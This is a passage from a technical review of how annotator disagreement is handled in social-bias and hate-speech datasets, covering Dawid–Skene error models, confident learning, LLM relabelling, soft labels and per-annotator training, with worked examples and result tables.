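Some researchers treat disagreement as information about people's different perspectives. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on how researchers choose annotators and combine their labels. They argue that toxicity has no universal correct answer, so a majority vote silences minorities. They add that high agreement can be artificial, because researchers drop dissenting annotators or because workers who fear losing their pay guess what the client wants. In one study they cite, changing who was on a panel changed 14% of decisions about toxicity.

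The opposing view is that many split votes have more ordinary causes, such as rushed annotators, guidelines that don't cover the case, or replies that make sense only alongside the message they answer. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, separate problems caused by instructions from those caused by annotators or by cultural context. They give the example of a supportive phrase in African American English that people unfamiliar with the dialect often label hateful. These annotators have misunderstood the phrase, so recording their answer as a perspective would keep the mistake in the data.

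People who take this view can also argue for prescriptive guidelines on the grounds that a classifier needs one definition of bias, even when annotators disagree for good reasons. A moderation system has to decide whether to flag a post, and the person who wrote it can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone.

Developers can treat disagreement as information and still give some opinions more weight than others. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that people with stronger racist beliefs saw less racism in anti-Black posts. Including their labels helps predict how the public will react to a post, but it could make a classifier worse at recognising prejudice. Munir and colleagues would give more weight to people with relevant experience, and they reject age, gender and race as substitutes for it. Developers would then have to decide whose experience is relevant to each text.

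The review doesn't estimate how much disagreement comes from mistakes. Answering that question requires experiments that remove one possible cause at a time.

**Attention checks.** Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues included two obviously hateful posts and one purely informative post in their first study to check whether participants were paying attention. They excluded 371 of the 1,228 people they recruited (30%) for failing these checks or not confirming that they understood the definition. The results were similar when they included everyone, so careless participants don't explain the link between stereotypes and labels. This comparison doesn't show how much of the total disagreement came from carelessness, and easy checks miss people who read properly but mislabel a difficult post.

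Asking annotators to label the same posts again, once they have forgotten their first answers, can show how much of their disagreement is stable. Suppose two annotators disagree on 24% of posts, as they did about offensiveness in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. If annotators also contradicted themselves on 24% of posts, there would be no sign of lasting differences between people. If they contradicted themselves on only 5%, most of the disagreement would be stable. Stable answers can still be wrong, because someone who misunderstands a rule may misapply it every time.

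Chew and colleagues developed a statistical model for annotation data. It separates the difficulty of a text, an annotator's general tendencies, their interpretation of that text, and temporary influences such as tiredness. They tested it on natural language inference data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, in which the four annotators had later reviewed their own answers.

Whether items or annotators mattered more depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus, an item one standard deviation harder than average had 2.1 times the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average had 1.35 times the odds. When they counted only answers that annotators themselves later rejected, the odds ratios were 1.05 for items and 3.3 for annotators.

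The researchers conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. But their third analysis, of how annotators judged one another's answers, gave more mixed evidence. The variance was 1.16 for the judges' strictness, 0.94 for the items and only 0.23 for particular pairs of annotators who tended to accept or reject each other's answers. With four annotators, one unusually strict person could have a large effect. The researchers also acknowledge that even a pair who consistently agree may share a bad habit. The test involved no judgments about social bias, so it can't show how much disagreement about stereotypes is stable.

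Researchers could randomly give annotators either the original guidelines or a clearer version, then compare their agreement on the same texts. They could test the effect of missing context in the same way, by showing only some annotators the surrounding conversation. In a media bias experiment close to the first test, Wessel and colleagues found that longer definitions had little effect on average ratings. Training doesn't guarantee agreement either. Haber and colleagues' trained annotators still had many split votes.

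Clearer rules should still help with some posts. One comment in the Social Bias Inference Corpus criticises men who use insulting names for their girlfriends. Three annotators called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, perhaps because it repeats the insults. A rule about quoting insults to condemn them would probably settle that case. A rule that jokes about politicians are inoffensive could also settle the three-to-three split over the Trump joke, but the annotators who were offended might follow the rule and still find the joke just as offensive.

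## Statistical methods for finding and correcting wrong labels

Rereading tens of thousands of texts is expensive, so researchers have developed statistical methods to estimate which labels are probably wrong. Some methods use the pattern of votes among annotators, and others use the predictions of a classifier trained on the labels. More recently, researchers have had language models relabel the texts.

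### Estimating how often each annotator is wrong

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, even if one is far more accurate than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a model that estimates each person's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They were interested in errors in patient records, but the model also works for annotated text.

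The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every text has one correct label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has an error table, which gives the probability of each answer for each correct label. The model also assumes that annotators make their errors independently of one another. The estimation goes back and forth between the labels and the annotators:

1. Start with provisional labels, usually the share of votes for each category.
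2. Treat those labels as correct, and work out each annotator's error table and how common each category is.
3. Use the error tables and category shares to recalculate the probability of each label for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators judge the sentence "He's 70, so I'll set up the computer for him." By step 3, the model has estimated that 30% of all texts are stereotypes, that annotators A and B are right 60% of the time, and that C is right 90% of the time. A and B say the sentence is not a stereotype, and C says it is. The model multiplies the share of each category by the probability of the three votes:

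- Stereotype: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0432
- Not a stereotype: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0252

The probability that the sentence is a stereotype is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 0.63, so C's vote outweighs the other two. The result depends heavily on the estimate of C's accuracy. If C were right only 80% of the time, the probability would be 0.43 and the majority label would stand.

Chew and colleagues describe GLAD, a later extension that also estimates how difficult each text is. GLAD still assumes one correct label per text.

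### When a minority reading looks like an error

That assumption can penalise an annotator who understands something the others miss. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences: 30 open stereotypes, 50 neutral sentences and 20 with a coded phrase that only members of the targeted community recognise as a stereotype. Annotators A and B are outsiders and label only the 30 open cases "stereotype". Annotator C belongs to the community and labels the 20 coded sentences "stereotype" as well.

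The majority vote labels 30 texts as stereotypes. Against those provisional labels, A and B appear to make no errors, while C appears to raise false alarms on 20 of the other 70 texts. The model therefore gives C's "stereotype" votes less weight. Even with an assumed error rate of 5% for A and B, it would give each coded sentence only about a 0.4% chance of being a stereotype.

In fact, C was right every time, and A and B missed 40% of the stereotypes. The calculation favours the wrong explanation because it assumes that errors are independent, which makes A and B unlikely to miss the same 20 sentences. If another member of the community replaced B, the calculation would favour the correct explanation.

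Differences of this kind occur in real data. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared raters who identified as African American or LGBTQ with raters who didn't, and found that the groups' ratings differed in several cases. The difference alone doesn't show which group was right about a particular comment. A developer can get some evidence by checking which texts an annotator disagrees with others about. A careless annotator should disagree across all kinds of text, while one with specialist knowledge should disagree mainly on texts about one group.

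*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts how members of the targeted group would rate a text and flags the text as possibly mislabelled if the predicted ratings disagree with the majority's. The model's predictions of the target group's average ratings were 22% better than a baseline's. This method needs information about the annotators' backgrounds or opinions, which few datasets include.

### Too few labels from each annotator

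Dawid–Skene needs to know which annotator gave each label, and it needs enough labels from each person to estimate an error table. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, give the figures for three datasets that do include individual labels:

| Dataset | Annotators | Average labels per text | Average labels per annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 307 | 3.2 | 479 |
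| Multi-Domain Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 5 | 64 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 7,912 | 2.3 | 17 |

About a quarter of the Measuring Hate Speech comments are hateful by the dataset's score, so a typical annotator would have seen four or five hateful ones. Missing one more of these would raise the annotator's estimated miss rate by at least 20 percentage points. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) kept only annotators with at least 20 labels and texts with at least two annotators, which left 6,227 of the dataset's roughly 39,600 texts.

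Most public datasets contain only the aggregated label, so developers usually can't use Dawid–Skene on a merged dataset. Even with every annotator's labels, comparing the sources would be difficult because different people labelled each one. The model would estimate the correct labels in each source mainly from that source's own votes. If one team told its annotators to label anti-stereotypes as neutral and another told its annotators to label them as biased, the model could rate both groups as highly accurate. Some labels, such as those on the sentences that GPT-4 rewrote for the Expanded Multi-Grain dataset, never came from a vote.

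### Confident learning

Confident learning needs only one label per text. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) combined several earlier ideas into a method that compares the stored labels with a classifier's predictions. The classifier must predict labels only for texts it hasn't trained on, since it may have memorised the labels of the others. Developers can split the data into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every text has a prediction.

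The method next sets a threshold for each category, which is the average probability the classifier gives that category for texts labelled with it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "stereotype" and 0.90 for "neutral". A text labelled "neutral" with a 0.75 probability of being a stereotype is above the "stereotype" threshold, so the method counts it as a likely stereotype. A text labelled "stereotype" with a 0.85 probability of being neutral reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds keep the method from flagging every rare label as wrong when the classifier favours the common category.

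For 150 texts labelled "stereotype" and 850 labelled "neutral", the count might look like this:

| Stored label | Likely stereotype | Likely neutral | Below both thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotype | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Neutral | 15 | 485 | 350 |

The 35 texts whose stored and likely labels differ are suspected errors. To estimate the overall error rate, the method applies each row's proportion of suspected errors to all the texts with that label. Here, 20% of 150 texts plus 3% of 850 gives about 56 wrong labels, or 5.6% of the dataset. Developers can then reread, relabel or remove the suspected errors before training.

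Northcutt and colleagues proved that confident learning finds every label error exactly when the chance of a wrong label depends only on the text's correct category and the classifier's predictions aren't too far off. Social bias data often breaks the first condition, because annotators may be more likely to mislabel posts in an unfamiliar dialect or about a particular group.

The method can fail completely when a whole source contains the same labelling mistake. The Multi-Grain dataset contains about 17,000 anti-stereotypes from StereoSet labelled "neutral". A classifier trained on three-quarters of the data would learn from nearly 13,000 of these. It would then predict "neutral" for the rest, and their stored labels would look correct. If similar sentences in a smaller source were labelled as biased, the method would flag those labels instead.

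Developers could instead train on every source except one and compare the predictions with the labels in the source they left out. This could reveal a mistake that runs through one source, but differences in topic, style and definition would also make many labels look wrong, so someone would still have to read the texts and the guidelines.

### How many errors confident learning finds

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in well-known test sets, then had crowdworkers check them. Checking the flagged labels shows how many of them are wrong, but not how many errors the method missed.

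*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested confident learning against a review of 40,000 scanned pages sorted by document type. The reviewers found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated an error rate between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of eleven classifiers supplied the predictions, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label found 23.5% to 38.4% of the bad labels, and between 38% and 53% of those flags were correct. Results for short texts may differ, but a short list of flagged labels is not good evidence that a dataset has few errors.

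Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, tested confident learning on data where label errors vary by group. In one simulation, 40% of the positive examples from a minority group were wrongly labeled negative. Using ordinary confident learning to remove suspected errors left that group with a higher rate of missed positives than removing examples at random. The method's single classifier had mostly learned the patterns of the larger group, so it flagged the wrong examples in the smaller one.

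To find wrong labels, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier and set separate thresholds for each group. They tested this on hate speech about young adults and older people. Annotators had answered a direct question about hate speech and detailed questions about insult, violence and other features, and the researchers treated a score based on the detailed questions as the correct answer. Separate classifiers found significantly more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, with similar precision. However, both kinds of label came from the same survey, so the test couldn't detect errors that affected all of an annotator's answers.

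### Low confidence and human disagreement

A related method uses a classifier's confidence in each stored label during training. Earlier research had found that labels with consistently low confidence were more likely to be wrong. Anand and colleagues tested whether low confidence might also reflect disagreement among annotators. They measured confidence as the average probability the classifier gave each stored label over all training passes.

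The correlation between the classifier's confidence and the share of annotators who agreed with the majority was 0.37 for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 0.44 for the offensive tweets and 0.45 for Measuring Hate Speech. The classifier was trained on only one label for each text, so it had no direct information about the disagreement. These moderate correlations mean that agreement accounts for 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence.

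A second model also received each annotator's identifier and learned to predict that annotator's label. For texts where the first classifier had low confidence in the majority label, this model tended to assign higher confidence to the minority votes than to the majority votes. In some cases the majority was probably wrong. For example, most annotators labeled a joke about Jewish people's noses and greed inoffensive, but Anand and colleagues considered the minority label more suitable. The correct label is less clear for other texts, such as the tweet "START PUNCHING BACK !!!", which the majority labeled offensive.

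*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives more evidence that disputed labels aren't all careless mistakes. In HateXplain, annotators highlighted the words that led to their decision. The study looked at posts that some annotators labeled "hateful" and others "offensive". Among pairs who chose different labels, 73.1% had highlighted substantially the same words, and their highlights overlapped at least as much as those of pairs who agreed. Most of these annotators had noticed the same words but disagreed about how serious they were, although some may have misunderstood the label definitions.

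Low confidence is therefore a reasonable way to choose texts for a manual audit, but a poor reason to delete them.

### Relabelling with language models

Language models can relabel a whole dataset cheaply. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared labels from language models with labels from crowdworkers as training data for hate speech classifiers. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model to select 25,974 about immigration. The task was to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

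Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the comments. At least three of them judged each of the 1,200 comments used for development and testing, and one judged each of the 3,800 in the human-labelled training set. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, labelled the whole pool. Both the crowdworkers and the models judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels.

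| Source of training labels | Comments | Cost of labels | Macro-F1 of the four classifiers | False alarms per missed comment | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725 to 0.740 | 2.1 | 2% to 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.724 to 0.760 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718 to 0.771 | 2.2 | 11% to 30% |
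| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Own hardware | 0.724 to 0.748 | 3.2 | 21% to 39% |

With the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than with the crowdworkers' labels, and the fourth scored 0.022 lower. When the two sets had the same number of comments, only one classifier differed noticeably, so much of the advantage came from having more labels for less money. Each human training label was one crowdworker's judgment, and the crowdworkers often disagreed (alpha was 0.43 to 0.49), so majority votes might have made better training data at a much higher price.

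GPT-5.2 also labelled more of the pool hostile when it answered one general question (30.2%) than when it answered two specific ones (21.8%). Even with two questions, it probably flagged too many comments by the crowdworkers' standard. Hakimi and colleagues point out that 21.8% is close to the 21.7% in the human-labelled evaluation data, but they had chosen the comments for that data so that 40% were ones GPT-5.2 had called hostile in the one-question version, compared with 30.2% of the pool. Adjusting for this suggests that the crowdworkers would have labelled only about 17% of the whole pool hostile.

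The language models made consistent mistakes on certain topics. GPT-5.2 labeled comments about border control "hostile" 49 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Using such labels to correct a merged dataset could replace scattered human errors with one consistent error, which confident learning would be unlikely to find.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found a similar tendency when GPT-5 mini relabelled 7,838 texts. The model's labels matched the human labels for 86.4% of the texts, and in 70% of the mismatches the human label was non-hateful and the model's label was hateful.

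Scores like these measure how well a model reproduces the majority answers of one panel under one set of instructions. We can use them to see whether a model flags more texts than the panel did, and to compare two models fairly on the same texts. Because every departure from the majority counts as an error, they can't show that a model is more accurate than the panel.

Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 of the test comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous. A model that always gave the expert's answer would therefore score about 88% against the majority labels, and one that repeated the crowd's mistakes could score higher. The researchers also replaced the majority labels with Dawid–Skene probabilities, and the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels still gave better results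 on the same three classifiers. But those probabilities came from the votes of the same six people, who were mostly white and all lived in Germany, so they can't show how immigrants would have judged the comments.

### When people check a model's suggestions

Powers, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in NLP*, built the GUS dataset, which marks the words in a sentence that express a generalisation, unfairness or a stereotype. A language model wrote most or all of the 3,739 sentences, such as "Women are gossips." GPT-4o suggested which words to mark, and five annotators with postgraduate training checked and corrected the suggestions. On a subset that two people annotated, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, and the F1 between their marked phrases was 0.82.

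Those figures are high for this kind of task, but two people who start from the same suggestions will agree whenever both accept them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community health, with or without suggestions from GPT-4.

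The majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. All five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and with 38% when the interface highlighted them. The suggestions didn't save any time. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unaided majority and 0.79 when scored against people who had seen its suggestions. Uses of one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

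The GUS annotators had more training than crowdworkers and met weekly to discuss difficult cases, so they may have been less likely to accept bad suggestions. Having some of them label a sample without suggestions would show how much the suggestions influenced them. The same concern applies to the manual review of GPT-4's sentences in the Expanded Multi-Grain dataset.

### Whether models reproduce the spread of human judgments

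A model can match most majority labels without showing how many people disagree with them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so using them as annotators can hide differences of opinion on subjects such as hate speech.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models estimate what share of annotators would give a text a particular label. On 1,000 random posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46. DeBERTa-V3, a much smaller model fine-tuned on human vote shares, reached 0.55.

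On 200 contested posts, where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, the best language model's estimates of how the annotators split were off by 17 percentage points on average. Always answering 50% would have done at least as well, because the true share was never more than about 17 points from 50%. The fine-tuned models were off by about 25 points.

Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons on contested texts, across hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In a sample they read, the reasoning models' outputs usually relied on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines the same way. They tested models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, so newer ones may do better.

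Language models may be more useful for estimating a group's average opinion. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Fallback to Frontline* that, under conditions they consider common, models can predict this average better than individual human annotators, including members of the group itself. This is plausible because one person's answer can be far from the group's average. Such predictions could help a developer who has no annotators from a targeted community, but an accurate average doesn't show how much the community's members disagree.

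Disagreement between models can also help identify difficult texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators. In the studies where people agreed reasonably well overall, the models' average agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. On the divisive texts, the models also disagreed more with one another, and most of them changed more of their answers after small changes to the prompt. Developers could use both patterns to decide which texts people should label, but they would miss texts on which all the models make the same mistake, as many models did on the border control comments.

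## Experiments that train on disagreement instead of a majority label

Careful annotators still disagree on some texts after wrong labels are corrected. To find out how best to use those texts, researchers train the same model on the same texts several times and change only how they treat the annotators' votes. Differences in the results should then come from that treatment or from chance variation between training runs. Most of these experiments concern hate speech or sexism, not stereotypes.

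### Four ways to use the same votes

Suppose five annotators judge the sentence "He's 70, so I'll set up the computer for him." Annotators A, B and C are under 40, and D and E are over 60. A, D and E label the sentence a stereotype, and B and C label it neutral.

| Treatment | What the model learns to predict | Target for this sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Stereotype |
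| Soft label | The share of annotators who chose each category | 0.6 stereotype, 0.4 neutral |
| One output per annotator | Each annotator's own answer | Stereotype for A, D and E; neutral for B and C |
| One output per demographic group | The answers of each group's members | One in three under 40 and everyone over 60 say stereotype |

Models that predict the labels of individual annotators or groups have a small final layer for each one and share the rest of the model. Every text therefore helps train the shared part, whoever labelled it, while the final layers capture differences between people. A developer who needs a single answer has to combine the outputs, for example by majority vote.

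Dawid–Skene probabilities can also serve as soft targets, but they express doubt about one correct answer, whereas vote shares record the spread of opinion.

### What a split vote does during training

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets. For two categories, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

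Here p is the predicted probability of "stereotype" and q is the target. If three of five annotators choose "stereotype", q is 1 with the majority (hard) label and 0.6 with the soft label.

| Prediction (p) | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

Each training step moves the model's raw score, which it converts into a predicted probability p, in proportion to q − p, where q is the label. When p is 0.6, the hard label of 1 still pushes the score up with a strength of 0.4, while the soft label of 0.6 leaves it unchanged. When p is 0.9, the hard label pushes the score up with a strength of 0.1, and the soft label pushes it down with a strength of 0.3. The soft-label loss can't fall below 0.673 for this sentence, so a higher loss doesn't mean the soft-label model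 is worse.

Over a whole dataset, training on hard and soft labels can produce more similar models than this example suggests. Suppose a model is trained on many sentences like this one, which 60% of all possible annotators would call stereotypes, and three random annotators judge each sentence. The majority label would be "stereotype" for about 65% of the sentences, so a well-fitted hard-label model would predict about 0.65 and a soft-label model about 0.60. If 80% of annotators would call the sentences stereotypes, the predictions would be about 0.90 and 0.80. In both cases, both models would label the sentences stereotypes. Soft labels should therefore change a model's confidence more than its yes-or-no answers.

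### Choosing a different single label

The simplest experiments keep one label per text but choose it differently. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) compared majority labels with minority labels, the answers that the fewest annotators gave. They used minority labels mainly to see what a majority vote discards.

One of their datasets was "Call Me Sexist, But", which Machlovi and colleagues also merged. In the test set, 31.5% of posts were sexist under the majority labels and 34.3% under the minority labels. BERT classified 31.5% of posts as sexist after training on majority labels and 43.4% after training on minority labels. For RoBERTa, the figures were 28.3% and 48.6%.

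In Pandya and colleagues' experiment, annotators were unanimous on only 66% of the posts, so switching to minority labels reversed about a third of them. Roughly 18% of posts became "sexist" and 16% became "not sexist", so the totals changed little. The conclusion that models can amplify a small difference in the labels therefore understates how much the labels differed.

In a second dataset, which covers 11 kinds of sexism, majority votes favoured the more obvious kinds. Five subtler or more harmful kinds, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, made up 10.9% of the majority labels but 26.1% of the minority labels. Models trained on majority labels can predict a rare category even less often than it appears in those labels. Condescending explanations made up 3.3% of the majority labels in the test data, but both models predicted them only 0.15% of the time.

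A model would also learn many mistakes from minority labels. In a sample of 100 disputed posts from "Call Me Sexist, But", Pandya and colleagues considered only 69% of the disagreements reasonable.

Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) worked with 11,021 Turkish tweets in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*. Annotators could assign several categories to a tweet, from no hate speech to threats, so some votes had no clear winner. The table shows how well BERT-based models separated hateful from non-hateful tweets, depending on how these votes were handled.

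| Training data | Macro-F1 on unanimous test tweets | Macro-F1 on test tweets with a clear majority, including unanimous ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous tweets only | 0.880 | 0.732 |
| Tweets with a clear majority | 0.851 | 0.832 |
| All tweets, with the milder label for ties | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| All tweets, with the more severe label for ties | 0.835 | 0.836 |

A model trained only on unanimous tweets scored 10 points lower on the broader test set than one trained on every tweet with a clear majority. It scored 3 points higher when tested only on unanimous tweets, so a developer who used only that test would have reached the opposite conclusion. Dehghan and colleagues give one score per strategy, with no range across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

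They considered three annotators per tweet too few for soft labels. But they also asked annotators to rate the strength of the hate speech from 0 to 10. An average rating works much like a soft label because it preserves intermediate judgments. A model trained on average ratings had a macro-F1 of 0.784, slightly better than the 0.771 of a model trained on the same ratings converted to "hate" or "no hate".

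### Soft labels and separate outputs for annotators

Three experiments compared majority labels with one output per annotator, and two of them also included soft labels:

- Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 annotators had labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each.
- *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* trained BERT on HateXplain, with an output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts.
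- Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all its comments for sexism. The scores below are averages over two Arabic language models and the three dialects.

| Data | Score against majority labels | Majority vote | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
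| Gab posts | F1 for hate speech | 0.573 | Not tested | 0.595 |
| HateXplain | Accuracy | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Arabic comments | Macro-F1 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

The model with separate outputs showed a clear gain only on the Gab posts, and that gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59, but recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60, so the model also missed more hate speech.

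Each annotator's output needs enough labels from that annotator. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also tested their method on six emotions in GoEmotions, where some of the 82 annotators had no positive examples of an emotion in the training data. With all the annotators included, separate outputs beat majority labels on two emotions. When only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels were included, separate outputs beat majority labels on four, although the ranges of scores across runs largely overlapped. Training a complete model for each annotator worked badly even on the Gab posts, with an F1 of 0.535, because each model was trained only on the posts one person had labeled.

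A lack of data may also explain the result on HateXplain, where some outputs were trained to distinguish three categories on as few as 50 posts. On disputed posts that the majority had labelled "offensive", accuracy was 0.45 with majority labels and 0.25 with separate outputs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* also combined the outputs differently from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues. It averaged the probabilities and attributes this method to them, but they used a majority vote among the outputs.

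All three HateXplain models were right on 80% to 83% of unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% of disputed ones. The paper concludes that changes in training can't repair these labels and that annotation has to change, for example to a graded scale of harm. The accuracy gap alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. When annotators split two to one, another panel might well reverse the majority, so even a perfect model of the annotators would score lower on those posts.

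The treatments did affect how confident the models were in their mistakes. On mislabelled posts that had divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with separate outputs. Lower confidence in wrong answers is useful if a moderation system sends uncertain posts to a person.

### Whether the models recognise disputed texts

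Bazaid and Zubiaga also measured how far each model's predicted share of "sexist" votes was from the real share. The average error was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs. Only five of the 16 comparisons with majority labels showed a difference that could be distinguished from chance, and in one of those five the error increased.

Training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six of eight. The models had mostly become less confident about all comments. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the soft-label models rated the disputed one as more uncertain 60% to 66% of the time (chance is 50%). A simple model based on word frequencies did so 59% to 60% of the time.

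Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had more success on the Gab posts. The spread of their 18 outputs followed the annotators' disagreement better than standard measures of a single model's confidence did. The spread averaged 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.170 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 0.25.

The difference between the two studies may come from their data. If most Gab posts are obviously harmless, a model can predict much of the disagreement just by detecting posts that might be hateful. That works less well for the Arabic comments, because all three annotators agreed that 24% of them were sexist.

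A large language model can also take disagreement into account without further training. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra either whether a comment was sexist or how many of three annotators would call it sexist. Across the three dialects combined, asking for the number of annotators raised macro-F1 from 0.799 to 0.809 and reduced the error in the model's predicted vote shares from 23 to 20 points. For four smaller Arabic models, however, asking for the number lowered macro-F1 in 15 of 16 comparisons.

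### One output for each group

Pooling the labels of a whole group gives each output more training data. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) built a model with one output for each annotator group and one for each targeted group. To predict how Asian annotators would judge a post about Black people, the model adds the scores from its "Asian annotator" and "Black target" outputs. With four annotator groups and four targeted groups, this design needs eight outputs, compared with 16 if every combination has its own.

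On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.65 when its prediction of the targeted group's judgment was used as the final answer. A model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text scored 0.55, and one with outputs only for the targeted groups scored 0.49. The gap in recall between the best- and worst-detected groups was 17 points, compared with 23 and 29 for the other two models. When software had to identify the targeted group, the new model's macro-F1 fell to 0.59, but it still did best.

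Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their model with an ordinary one trained on majority or soft labels, so their results don't show how much separate outputs for each group improve on either. They compared two ways of treating disagreement within a group. Keeping every member's label gave a macro-F1 of 0.65, and reducing each group's labels to one per post gave 0.64, a difference within the variation between runs.

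Operators can change how much each group's judgment counts without retraining this model. This makes the choice of whose judgment to follow explicit, but the studies of annotators found that members of a group often disagree with one another. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters annotators by how often they agree and trains one output per cluster. This did better than either majority labels or one output per annotator, and it took less computing than modelling every annotator.

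### How the choice of score affects the result

Suppose a test set contains only stereotypes. A confident model gives every text a 0.95 probability of being a stereotype. A cautious model gives 0.6 to texts on which the annotators voted three to two and 0.8 to texts on which they were unanimous. Both models label every text a stereotype, so they have the same F1.

A score based on vote shares would distinguish the models, but which one scored better would depend on the test set. If a third of the texts are disputed, the confident model is off by 15 percentage points on average and the cautious one by 13. If only a fifth are disputed, the confident model is off by 11 points and the cautious one by 16.

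Rankings can change just as much in practice. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. The team that came first when judged against majority labels came between 14th and 16th against the distribution of votes. DETESTS-Dis, a 2024 competition on racial stereotypes in Spanish, also scored systems against both hard and soft labels.

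The Learning with Disagreements competitions have gradually dropped majority labels from their scoring. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes the second edition, which covered subjects such as hate speech and misogyny and used both F1 and a comparison of vote distributions. Its organisers considered it an open question how best to evaluate systems. The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), scored only predictions of vote distributions and of individual annotators' answers. Its four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference, so it provides only indirect evidence about social bias.

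Individual answers were hard to predict in the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. The best system got 28.9% of the answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Predicting vote shares went somewhat better, with the best system off by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most common distribution.

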